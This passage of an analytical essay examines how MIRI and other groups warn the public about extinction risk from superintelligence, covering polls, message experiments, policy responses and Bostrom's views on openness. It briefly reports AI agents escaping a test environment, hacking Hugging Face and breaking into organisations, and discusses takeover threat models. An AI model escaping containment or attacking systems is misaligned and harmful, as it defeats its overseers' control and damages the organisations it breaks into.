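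People with very different politics have endorsed the warning so far. MIRI (2025) lists endorsements of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* from the actor Whoopi Goldberg, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and retired national security officials. Support for a ban may be less evenly spread among politicians. In late 2026, Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quoted two members of Congress: Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat who wanted to ban superintelligence, and Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent. Common Dreams is a progressive news site, so its choice of politicians is weak evidence about Congress as a whole. But if one party adopts the cause, the other may oppose it for that reason alone.

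MIRI has found that people are more receptive when they hear about the danger from sources they already trust. For 2026 it planned to produce less new material and to help other people explain the danger to their own audiences. This could limit polarisation, because a conservative broadcaster and a trade union can give the same warning without joining the same movement. But MIRI would have less control over the accuracy of the warnings.

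### Fewer researchers and a drifting movement

One reader of Bourgon's announcement predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence but would put people off technical research. The worry is reasonable, because a student who hears a well-known alignment group call the problem too hard may choose another career. But a halt would give technical researchers the time that MIRI thinks they lack, and publicity may attract more students to the problem. Nobody has measured which effect is larger. Attendees at one AI safety summit broadly agreed that a shortage of talent was the main limit on the field. They also wanted much more investment in advocacy and policy, which would compete for some of the same people.

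A colleague of Bourgon's dissented in the announcement. The colleague accepted a short-term push on communications but thought MIRI was best at research. They wanted MIRI to help write safety standards and to aim technical arguments, backed by experiments where possible, at government scientists, regulators and decision-makers at AI companies. Over the next one to three years, they expected more from persuading those people than from new laws. MIRI later built up a team for technical research on governance, which answered part of this criticism. The remaining disagreement was over whom to persuade first, which depends heavily on how much time is left. A research consensus can take a decade to form, and a company's decision-makers can change their minds when a rival gets ahead.

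The OpenAI employee who doubted that anyone could rank the two problems by difficulty also worried that a mass movement would turn against useful research. Some environmentalists oppose nuclear energy and carbon capture because these technologies might make people feel better without solving what they see as the real problem. The employee saw the same attitude in people who dismissed interpretability research as a way for companies to look responsible. Critics replied that the environmental movement had also won national laws and hundreds of billions of dollars for clean technology. The employee agreed that it had done well for renewable energy, but thought money would speed up alignment much less because progress in alignment is harder to measure.

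The comparison is fair, although the employee had an interest in the outcome, which they disclosed. How well it applies depends on what the movement asks for. Members and critics can tell more easily when a campaign has changed direction if it asks for a particular treaty rather than for "safe AI", which is vague enough to cover many different demands. MIRI has drafted such a treaty, but it leaves grass-roots campaigning to others, so it may have little say if campaigners start to demand something else.

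### Whether warnings advertise the prize

A warning that AI could become more powerful than all of humanity may be an attention hazard, because it could tempt some people to build such a system. Warnings, and the people who gave them, seem to have influenced the founders of two leading AI companies.

*How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (Hagey, 2025) describes how Yudkowsky inspired one of DeepMind's founders and shaped the early AI investments of the venture capitalist Peter Thiel. According to DT Next's *DoomsdAI*, Yudkowsky introduced the founders to Thiel in 2010, and Thiel became DeepMind's first major investor. Google bought the company in 2014.

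Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, published the same year, argued that such a machine could destroy humanity. Elon Musk recommended it publicly that summer. Early in 2015 Sam Altman praised it in a blog post, where he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. That December Altman, Musk and others launched OpenAI to build advanced AI themselves. Hagey writes that conversations with Thiel about DeepMind's progress also influenced Altman.

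Altman has since called Yudkowsky "critical" to the founding of OpenAI, and DT Next reports that he also thought Yudkowsky might deserve a Nobel Peace Prize. *The end is nigh*, Alton's article in the Spectator, cites the first remark as evidence of Yudkowsky's importance. Altman is one of the few people who know why OpenAI began, but he also had a reason to tease a critic who wants his company shut down. Big Think quotes Yudkowsky as telling the journalist Ezra Klein that the day OpenAI launched was the day he realised humanity "probably wasn't going to survive this".

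DeepMind's founders were already trying to build advanced AI when Yudkowsky gave them access to an investor, Thiel. A safety organisation can avoid repeating this by not helping AI companies find money. OpenAI is the better example of an attention hazard, because some of its founders had read the warnings, believed much of what they read, and responded by starting a company.

Defenders of public warning can answer that somebody would have built these systems anyway. By 2012 neural networks were beating older methods at recognising images, and Google and other large companies were soon competing to hire the researchers who understood them. Chips were getting cheaper for reasons unrelated to Bostrom or Yudkowsky. Large companies would therefore very likely be building powerful AI today even without the warnings, but the argument is less convincing about timing. DeepMind looked for money when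 few investors took AGI seriously, and OpenAI gave Google a determined rival years before ChatGPT. Without these two labs the race might have started later, but perhaps among people who cared less about safety. The early warnings probably sped up AI development, but nobody can say whether by months or by years.

Those warnings reached a small circle of rich technologists when hardly anyone else was interested. A warning to voters now reveals much less, because the companies themselves promote superintelligence. Common Dreams reports that Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, announced in late 2026 that "superintelligence is arriving" and could soon outperform the best people in almost every field. He meant this partly as a warning, but an investor could easily read it as a sales pitch. With companies making such statements, a nonprofit's leaflet is unlikely to give anybody the idea of building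 superintelligence.

Governments may respond differently, which matters particularly because MIRI wants to reach national security advisers. An official who learns that superintelligence could out-plan any enemy, but who believes his own country could control it, has a reason to build it first. OpenAI's founders had reached a similar position, since they accepted that the technology would be immensely powerful and thought they could make it turn out well. The most dangerous warning is therefore one that convinces people that superintelligence would be powerful but not that it would be hard to control. MIRI's message that *anyone* who builds it will die, whichever country they work for, is meant to remove the incentive to race, but it works only on people who believe both that superintelligence would be that powerful and that it would be that hard to control.

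### The TIME article

In March 2023 TIME magazine published Yudkowsky's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down*. He proposed an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or their armed forces. Governments would track all sales of GPUs, the chips used to train AI. If a country outside the agreement was building a large GPU cluster, he wrote, governments should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted diplomats to make clear that preventing extinction by AI mattered more than preventing a full nuclear exchange.

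The article drew far more attention than MIRI was used to. According to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), it was the most viewed page on TIME's website for a week and led to a worried question at a White House press briefing. Much of the criticism was about the airstrikes. One forum user objected that a prominent member of the community was asking governments to commit in advance to attacking other countries, including nuclear powers. The user saw this as reasoning in which a large enough danger seems to justify anything.

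Another forum user suggested to MIRI that the sentence had made the argument easy to mock. A member of MIRI's communications staff, who had helped edit the article before joining, agreed. The staff member said MIRI had not foreseen how people would react and would probably have made the meaning clearer if it had, adding, "I'm comfortable calling that a mistake." Yudkowsky added several clarifications to a copy of the article on LessWrong.

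Better wording could have shown that Yudkowsky meant a last resort for enforcing an international agreement, not a campaign of violence by private citizens. He could have pointed out that states have used force to stop dangerous technology before, as when Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981. But rewording would not have satisfied the critic who was worried about nuclear powers, because the proposal did apply to countries that had never joined the agreement. MIRI's admission covers only the phrasing. The plain wording at least let people who think risking nuclear war is worse than risking superintelligence see that they disagree with Yudkowsky's actual position.

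### Full belief or moderate language

Several people advised MIRI's communications manager to be more diplomatic. They told her to stay within the range of opinion that politicians take seriously, build credibility, and avoid losing it by sounding strange. MIRI declined for three reasons. Many other groups already take the moderate approach, and MIRI believes many of their staff privately agree with it but soften the message in public. It also thinks audiences can tell when someone is manipulating them. Most importantly, it doubts that a mild message could motivate a measure as drastic as a worldwide halt. It accepted that some people might stop inviting it to meetings as a result.

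The first of these reasons is the most persuasive, and it does not require every organisation to be blunt. If one organisation openly asks for a halt, politicians will at least have heard of the idea, and groups that want testing or licensing may look reasonable by comparison. But an official who dislikes the most extreme group may also dismiss its more moderate allies. The third reason assumes that a halt is the goal. For an organisation that would be satisfied with a law on testing, moderate language may be both honest and effective.

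Moderation is not always dishonest. Hinton, for example, would give governments a much lower estimate of the risk of extinction than his own. Someone might give the lower figure to avoid sounding extreme, or because other experts are less worried and he thinks their opinions deserve weight. If he gives both figures and explains the difference, the public can judge for itself. Moderate language can also reassure people by accident. One critic of Anthropic parodied its public messages as those of a normal company with a cheerful interest in responsibility, a tone that doesn't suit a technology that might kill everyone.

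People often confuse what a warning claims with how it is delivered. One MIRI supporter thought the tone of the TIME article was unprofessional but that Bourgon, making the case for the same organisation on a Politico podcast, had sounded "very grounded and reasonable". The supporter hoped Yudkowsky would move towards Bourgon's style. A speaker can be calm without changing the message, so MIRI would give up much less by following this advice than by asking for a weaker policy.

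MIRI's staff struggled to agree on how to write for the public. Howe recalls that senior staff knew the many ways clever people misunderstand MIRI's arguments, while the new writers had experience explaining difficult ideas to ordinary audiences. Each group doubted that the other's approach would work. Their new website missed its 2024 launch dates, partly because the team made many false starts trying to be both approachable and exact. In *Communications in Hard Mode*, Howe also describes a continuing debate about emotion. Readers may think that a writer with strong feelings cannot be impartial, but he suspected that dispassionate writing alone would not move people to respond to a threat to their lives. For 2025, the team planned to publish sooner and accept some awkwardness.

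### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and its critics

Yudkowsky and Soares published a blunt warning in a book in September 2025. They claim that if anybody builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods and understanding, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die", and say they do not mean this as hyperbole. They think people can still prevent the disaster because nobody has built such a machine yet. MIRI acknowledged that journalists were often polarised, with some calling the book a must-read and others dismissing it.

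Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, criticised the book's evidence. They had a stake in the argument, since they published their review on the website of Mechanize, an AI company, and acknowledged having been told that their work would destroy the world. They complained that a chapter in which readers might expect evidence contained "effectively zero empirical research". A defender of the book answered that nobody can observe a future machine, and that it is silly to reject a logical argument about one just because it isn't an experiment. This is partly right, but the argument has premises about how training shapes an AI's goals, and researchers can test at least some of these on existing systems.

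Barnett had made the more general complaint in 2024. He said that MIRI hardly ever makes new predictions about what will happen *before* the catastrophe, so nobody can check its theory while there is still time. Yudkowsky's answer is that an end point can be easier to predict than the path to it. Commenters supplied examples. If a radioactive atom has a half-life of one minute, nobody can say when it will decay, but the chance that it will survive for an hour is

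(1/2)^60 ≈ 1 in a billion billion

Similarly, a person who cannot predict a single move by the chess program Stockfish can be sure that it will beat them.

Barnett accepted that such cases exist. But physicists can be confident about the atom because they have a well-tested theory of decay, and he had seen no comparable reason to expect one particular outcome from AI. The chess example also assumes much of what MIRI has to prove, namely that people and AI would be opponents, that each side would act as a single player, and that the AI would want to win. Another commenter pointed out that good theories usually predict something before the final outcome. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will appear next month, even if she cannot say what colour it is.

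Probability theory gives a reason to side with Barnett on part of this. A person's present estimate has to equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold after seeing new evidence, weighted by how likely each result is. Suppose someone puts the chance of doom at 80%, and thinks the next AI model is equally likely to be impressive or disappointing. If an impressive model would raise the estimate to 90%, a disappointing one must lower it to 70%:

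0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 70% = 80%

Bourgon wrote that GPT-4 and its predecessor had made some MIRI staff more pessimistic about how soon dangerous AI could arrive. Weaker models should then have made them more hopeful, so their views were open to evidence. MIRI would answer its critics better if it announced tests of its views in advance, as some of the biosecurity researchers did.

The lack of dated predictions also affects how MIRI's credibility would fare if the disaster did not come. Its researchers' median forecast in 2023 pointed to AGI in about 2032. If that year passes without disaster, many people will remember a false alarm and may ignore the next warning, even from groups that never gave a date. MIRI can reply that it predicts what will happen *if* somebody builds superintelligence, so a delay does not prove it wrong. This reply defends the claim better than it defends MIRI's reputation,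 because few people remember the conditions attached to a frightening headline.

A successful warning could be just as damaging to the people who gave it. If governments agreed to a halt and nobody died, sceptics could say there had never been any danger, as many people did after programmers spent years fixing the millennium bug. An organisation can prepare for this by stating early which results would make it less worried and acknowledging those results if they occur. Keeping quiet now to save credibility makes sense only if the danger will become clearer while people still have time to act. MIRI doubts this will happen, because it thinks it will be too late to act by the time anyone can demonstrate the most dangerous abilities.

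## What is known about the effects of public warnings

A public warning can fail in several ways. People may never hear it, or they may hear it and not believe it. They may believe it but worry more about rent and health care. Even if they do worry about it, legislators may not pass a law. Researchers therefore need separate evidence on whether a warning reached people, convinced them, changed their priorities and affected policy.

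### Reach

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list, and MIRI reports that interviews with Yudkowsky and Soares have had millions of views. MIRI found policymakers easier to talk to than a year earlier, and says several members of Congress told it the book had influenced them. MIRI did not name the members and cautioned that "it seems early to confidently assess the book's impact".

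Campaigners can also get more views by paying other creators. ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, had just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A video it paid another creator to make had 1.6 million views, and an episode of the popular programme SciShow that it sponsored had 1.8 million, over 200 times the total for its own channel. View counts don't show whether people watched to the end, remembered anything or had already heard the argument.

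Few people seem to have looked for more information after public warnings about AI. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low after the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement and the other major public warnings. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported that teenagers had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots.

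### Belief

Depending on the question, between a quarter and a third of Americans now take extinction by AI seriously. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to inform the public about such dangers, asks people in its surveys to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years, without mentioning AI. *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that 34% of the 300 people it surveyed in 2026 named AI or something similar, such as robots. The report gives the figure little weight by itself, because some participants gave careless or contradictory answers.

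Two other polls asked about AI directly. In October 2026, ABC News, The Washington Post and the polling firm Ipsos found that 33% of Americans saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The Argument, a political magazine, had polled 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June, and 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, according to *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026). The figures are close but measure different things, because somebody can list AI as the third most likely cause of extinction and still think all three very unlikely.

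People are more inclined to believe in smaller dangers. In the ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs and 54% that it would increase inequality. Extinction ranked lowest of the risks reported. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a mid-September YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, which found that most Americans worried about AI models harming people on their own, and that a larger share worried about people using the models to harm others.

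The ABC poll shows some sign of the political division that critics of public outreach feared, with 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans seeing a high risk of extinction. But CBS News found that opinions about AI did not closely follow party, and that people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about it in other ways.

### Priority

The Argument's poll also asked voters for their two most important issues, and only 6% named AI. Of all voters, 25% thought extinction likely but did not name AI. Going by these rounded figures, only about 2% of voters both thought extinction likely and named AI. The other 4% who named AI must have had different reasons, such as concern about their jobs.

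Polls give a very different impression when they don't make people choose between issues. The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation, polled Americans between 24 and 28 September 2026. About 80% said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). Respondents could call any number of things very important, whereas the other poll let them name only two top issues. The polls were also nearly four months apart, and AI agents broke into several organisations in between, so part of the difference may be a real change of opinion.

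The same pattern appeared abroad before those incidents. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to interest the public in AI risk, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work at the foundation, report that around 60% of people in various polls said they were concerned about losing control of AI. But respondents to the Seismic survey ranked AI as a lesser problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

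This is a serious gap in the case for warning the public, because politicians respond mainly to the issues that decide votes. Jain thinks it could close quickly. He compares AI with abortion, where polls did not show how much overturning *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court had done it. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that only a crisis would make voters care about AI in the same way. Warnings that work only after a disaster would be of little use if MIRI is right that humanity would not recover from the first one.

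### Slowing AI down, pausing it or banning it

Since at least 2023, most Americans have wanted AI to develop more slowly. That summer the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, paid YouGov to survey 1,001 people. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reports that 72% of voters wanted to slow AI down and 8% to speed it up. In the Associated Press poll of September 2026, 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. The polls used different questions, so the lower figure doesn't show that support for slowing AI has fallen, but it doesn't suggest a large rise either.

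In September 2023, the institute's next poll asked 1,118 Americans whether regulation should actively prevent superintelligence. According to Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?*, 63% of voters said yes. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition, later ran its own poll and reported in *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* that 64% wanted an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until somebody had proved it safe.

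Support for a ban shrinks when people can choose something milder. The AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 and described the survey in its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026). The institute's online summary, *The AI Safety Majority*, reports that 66% preferred mandatory safety standards and 21% preferred an outright ban. The effect was clearest in a question about a local data centre. Support for banning it was 57% when the alternative was a data centre with no special rules for AI, but fell to 38% when the alternative included mandatory safeguards.

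CBS News also found that very few people wanted to stop AI completely. Most thought the United States needed it to compete and should develop it faster than China, and many hoped for medical discoveries. Yet Common Dreams reported another poll that month in which more than two-thirds of voters agreed with a proposal to pause AI development until guardrails were in place and ban superintelligence completely. A voter who wants useful AI with strict rules and no superintelligence could consistently hold all these opinions. But because of the wording, campaigners for a ban and campaigners for safety standards can both claim to speak for the majority, so a politician has good reason to ask what alternative respondents were given.

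### Experiments with messages

Researchers need experiments to find out whether warnings change people's minds, because polls only show what people believe. The Existential Risk Observatory ran two of the earliest such experiments. In December 2022 Alexia Georgiadis showed 500 American and Dutch adults, in ten groups of 50, a news article or video about the danger from AI, and asked them the same questions before and after. *Paper summary*, a forum post about the study, reports that their average estimate of the chance of extinction by AI in the next century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. On average, 40% of participants added AI to their list of likely causes of extinction or moved it higher. The videos worked better than the articles.

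The Existential Risk Observatory repeated the study in April 2023 with 350 Americans. The table, from its *AI x-risk in the news*, shows how much each item changed the average answer.

| Article or video | Rise in estimated chance of extinction | Rise in concern, on a scale from 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| TIME, by Yudkowsky | 11 points | 1.3 |
| CNN | 9 points | 1.5 |
| CNBC | 9 points | 1.3 |
| The Economist | About 8 points | 1.5 |
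| Fox News video | About 8 points | 0.7 |
| Fox News article | About 4 points | 0.9 |
| TIME, by Barten and Yampolskiy | About 4 points | 1.3 |

Yudkowsky's article, which MIRI's staff later criticised for its sentence about airstrikes, raised the average estimate most. Readers therefore took the danger more seriously despite its bluntness, though The Economist and CNN raised their concern slightly more. The Observatory suggested that trusted outlets persuade better, since over 80% of participants had some trust in the top four and only 55–62% trusted Fox News. Trust can't be the whole explanation, because two articles in the same magazine had very different effects. With 50 people in each group, some of the differences are probably due to chance.

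Neither study had a control group, which is a serious weakness. Participants who give an estimate, read an article about extinction and then estimate again can easily guess which way the researchers expect their answer to move.

AI Impacts, a research group, tried to allow for this in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. It showed each person one of eleven short arguments and asked for their p(doom) before and after reading it. One argument was a decoy, which said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. In the main survey, 20% of people raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% didn't change them. The real arguments raised the average by about 1.3 percentage points, compared with 6.8 in the Observatory's first study. People rated the decoy the third most compelling of the eleven, although it raised fewer estimates than most of the real arguments.

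AI Impacts called its survey small and scrappy, but two of its findings should worry campaigners. In an early round, which printed counterarguments beneath each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates of the risk and 7 raised them. This matters because most real audiences also hear the other side. The argument from expert opinion, which campaigners use constantly, did worst. One reader suggested that the experts may have sounded reassuring, because the argument gave 5% as an example of what experts believe, while participants had started with an average of 24%.

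### Whether extinction warnings distract people from present harms

Critics of extinction warnings say they draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and faked pornography. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group saw five headlines with short introductions about extinction, a second saw five about present harms, a third saw five about benefits, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT rewrote all the headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ only in topic.

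The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. This is roughly equivalent to a quarter of readers moving up by one point. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the rise was 0.31 points, which was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for multiple tests.

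Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence that reading about extinction distracts people from present harms. In the second experiment, people who read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower out of ten, a borderline result after correction for multiple testing. In the third, larger experiment, the rating was slightly higher. The correction matters because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and about three would pass the usual significance test by chance even if the headlines had no effect. People in every group thought present harms more likely than extinction.

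This is good evidence that an extinction warning doesn't make an ordinary reader care less about biased algorithms. It can't show how such warnings affect money and officials' time, which are limited in a way that concern isn't. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, makes the same distinction and leaves open whether extinction warnings affect funding and regulators' attention.

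### Messages and messengers in 2025 and 2026

In March 2026 Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes, then answered counterarguments and questions from Greg Kestin, a physicist there, and from the audience. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compared the answers of 89 people who filled in a survey both before and after. The respondents' average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies went ahead largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

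| How much they already knew | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers' views changed most, which is encouraging for a campaign that wants to reach them. But the audience had chosen to attend a talk on a book with an alarming title, and 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. The study had no control group, and one of the two researchers was the speaker. The fall among experts came from just two people.

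Trippenbach and colleagues' findings were much more discouraging. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages, drawn from a list of 18 on six themes, and asked which was most compelling and which least. The aim was to find messages that would make people sign a petition or contact a representative. Of the six themes, jobs did best, children came second and existential risk came last. Trippenbach and colleagues think people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to imagine a danger with no precedent in their own lives.

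The method can only rank messages against each other, so the last-placed message may still persuade people. Nobody checked whether the winning messages led anyone to sign anything. Following the advice is also risky for a campaign, because a public angry about jobs may demand retraining or taxes on automation, neither of which would stop anyone from building superintelligence.

Engagious, a firm that tests political messages, compared messengers more directly in the summer of 2026. Focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women recorded their reactions as they listened to scripts. The July script quoted warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), which doesn't name a client, reports that liberals found this script fairly convincing but conservatives did not. In August the firm replaced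 the three executives with the story of how OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. People who might have dismissed the danger as scaremongering now found it plausible, and many were horrified.

Engagious calls the effect sizable but gives no figures. It also changed other parts of the script between the two rounds, and the news had changed too, so the comparison is much weaker evidence than a randomised trial. Still, the result fits the idea that people need a precedent before they can take an unfamiliar danger seriously. The July groups also supported all six policies in the script, such as compulsory incident reporting, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If that holds more widely, a campaign for moderate rules may not need to convince anyone that extinction is a risk, though a campaign for a worldwide halt probably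 does.

None of these studies reports a follow-up with its participants weeks later. *Paper summary* mentions earlier research in which about half of such effects lasted. If the same were true here, a rise of roughly three points would remain from the Observatory's first study. But that research followed different participants, and people in 2026 see a great deal of other news that could change their opinion of AI.

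### From statements to policy

The Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, the early signatories included Prince Harry, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, and the former national security officials Susan Rice and Mike Mullen. Like MIRI's book, the statement drew supporters with differing political views, but it did not commit any government to act.

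Several official decisions followed in the first half of 2026. Illinois passed what the Future of Life Institute called America's strongest AI safety bill. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that President Trump signed an executive order letting companies volunteer their most advanced models for government testing. In July, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked for a way to slow the industry down in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". OpenAI admitted the attack on Hugging Face the same month.

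In a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate its pace and for governments to cooperate globally. Senator Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, proposed the pause and the ban on superintelligence that most voters supported in the poll reported by Common Dreams. At the end of September, major AI companies signed an accord with the White House that provides for internal and external reviews.

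The accord is voluntary, like the testing scheme that came before the summer's incidents. It is weaker than what Amodei asked for and far weaker than what MIRI wants, since a company can pass a review and carry on building. Trump has called the warnings about AI a "hoax" and says that the United States must keep its lead over China. In October, *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reported that members of both parties had proposed laws, but none was likely to advance soon because Congress was in recess before the midterm elections. By then, a year of unusually prominent warnings had led to many proposals in Washington but no federal law to stop or slow the development of superintelligence.

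Campaigners report more progress with individual politicians. According to *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (Alfour, 2026), ControlAI briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little more than a year, and 112 supported its position on extinction, superintelligence and binding regulation. This is an impressive rate of agreement for a message that others had advised the group to tone down. However, the figures are ControlAI's own, and a lawmaker risks much less by endorsing a campaign than by voting for a law that the government opposes.

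### Why credit is hard to assign

The Existential Risk Observatory has asked its question about causes of extinction five times. Otto's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* gives the first four results, and the Observatory's later report adds the fifth. The last column lists some events from shortly before each survey or since the previous one.

| Survey | Named AI | Recent events |
|---|---|---|
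| December 2022 | 7% | Release of ChatGPT |
| April 2023 | 12% | Rapid spread of ChatGPT; Yudkowsky's TIME article |
| April 2024 | 15% | Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction |
| December 2025 | 24% | MIRI's book; *Statement on Superintelligence*; more capable models |
| Later in 2026 | 34% | Break-ins by AI agents; employees' letter; still more capable models |

Awareness rose by five points in the four months after ChatGPT appeared, but by only three in the following year, even though hundreds of experts and company leaders signed the Center for AI Safety's statement early in that year. This suggests that people learn more from what AI does than from what experts say about it, but with only 300 people in each, the surveys are too small to prove it. Even the ten-point rise in 2026 could really have been anything from about 3 to 17 points. Because the Observatory ran no survey between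 April 2024 and December 2025, nobody can tell whether most of that nine-point rise came before or after the book.

The Observatory attributes the latest rise to faster progress in AI and a "rogue AI summer" with heavy media coverage. This explanation is fairly candid, since the Observatory has an interest in believing that awareness campaigns work.

Public opinion of AI had also worsened before that summer. In March 2026, 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac University's pollsters that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points since April 2025, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). The agents' break-ins came later, so they can't explain this change. The book might explain some of it, but so might worries about work, since the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that seven in ten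 people expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. The large majority in favour of slowing AI down predates both this change and MIRI's communications team.

The change in company leaders' tone is just as hard to explain. Amodei and the employees who signed the letter could see the new models' abilities for themselves, without reading a popular book. But many people in the industry had known the arguments about superintelligence for a decade, and this may have helped them recognise the incidents as dangerous. A warning from 2014 could therefore have had some of its effect in 2026, when no one would think to count it.

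The effects of warnings and incidents may also depend on each other. Most people in Engagious' August focus groups had never heard of the attack on Hugging Face until the firm told them about it. The incident persuaded them only because somebody had turned it into a story and said what it might mean. Researchers could measure this by randomly assigning people who hadn't heard of a particular incident or warning to read about the incident, the warning, both or neither, then comparing how many in each group think extinction is likely.

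| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| No incident | 24% | 28% |
| Incident | 30% | 44% |

Here the warning alone adds 4 points and the incident alone adds 6, but the two together add 20. The extra 10 points come from the combination and can't be attributed to either one alone. The researchers should question everyone again after one month and six months, asking them both to estimate the risks of AI and to choose between AI and other issues.

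To find out whether a real campaign works, an organisation could advertise in some towns, chosen at random, and not in others. All the towns would hear about the same incidents and use the same new models, so any later difference between the two groups of towns would probably be due to the campaign. This would need many more people than most of the existing studies. If *p* is the share who already name AI and *d* is the rise the researchers hope to detect, the number of people they must question in each group is roughly

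n = 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

If p is 34%, the test would need about 1,400 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise of five points, and about 9,000 for a rise of two. It would need even more because people in the same town tend to resemble each other. Groups of 300 could reliably detect only a rise of about 11 points. ControlAI and MIRI both spend money on reaching the public, so they could build a test like this into a campaign they would run anyway. MIRI said in late 2025 that it needed someone to assess which kinds of communication work.

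Frequent surveys would help measure the effects of events that nobody can randomise. Publishers announce a book's release date months ahead, so pollsters can survey people weekly before and after it. Incidents come without notice, but a weekly survey would already be running when one happened. Comparing countries could also help, since news of a break-in by AI agents spreads between countries more easily than a sponsored video in English.

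Laws are harder to study because there are so few of them. A campaign that briefs lawmakers could meet them in random order, then compare the votes, speeches and endorsements of those it has met with those of lawmakers still waiting. ControlAI's 112 supporters would be much better evidence if the public also knew how many lawmakers had adopted the same position without a briefing. For a single decision such as the White House accord, historians will need drafts, emails and interviews with the officials involved. Early drafts containing demands that only the campaigners had been making would be good evidence of their influence. The campaigners would have a much weaker claim if the officials began writing in the week after an incident and borrowed their text from the companies.

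## Partial disclosure: staged release, selected readers and outside review

An organisation that thinks a result is dangerous can disclose it partially instead of publishing it in full or keeping it secret. It can release the result in stages, release only part of it, or show it to a few people first. In each case, somebody has to decide what to release, to whom and when.

### Bostrom on the kinds of openness

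In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2017) separately considered openness about science, source code, safety techniques, capabilities and goals, since a developer can be open about one and closed about another. He thought almost any extra openness would do good in the short run, because more people could use existing methods at little cost, but he expected the benefit to be small because researchers had already published so much.

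He was more worried about the long run, when developers might be close to building superintelligence. If they all have the same algorithms and code, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so the race becomes closer. Suppose the leader needs six months to make its system safe once it works. With a nine-month lead it can take those six months and stay ahead, but with a two-month lead a less careful rival would overtake it. A close race also discourages any safety measure that makes a system slower or less capable.

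In the long run, openness also makes it harder for a small group to keep the benefits of AI for itself. Outside criticism may help more with safety than with performance, because developers soon find out if their system doesn't work but can fool themselves for a long time about whether it is safe.

The balance depends partly on whom one wants to help. Almost 1% of the world's population dies each year, so someone who cares mainly about people alive today has a reason to want superintelligence soon, and openness may speed its arrival. Someone who gives future generations equal weight should care much more about the risk of extinction, which Bostrom thought a closer race between developers could increase.

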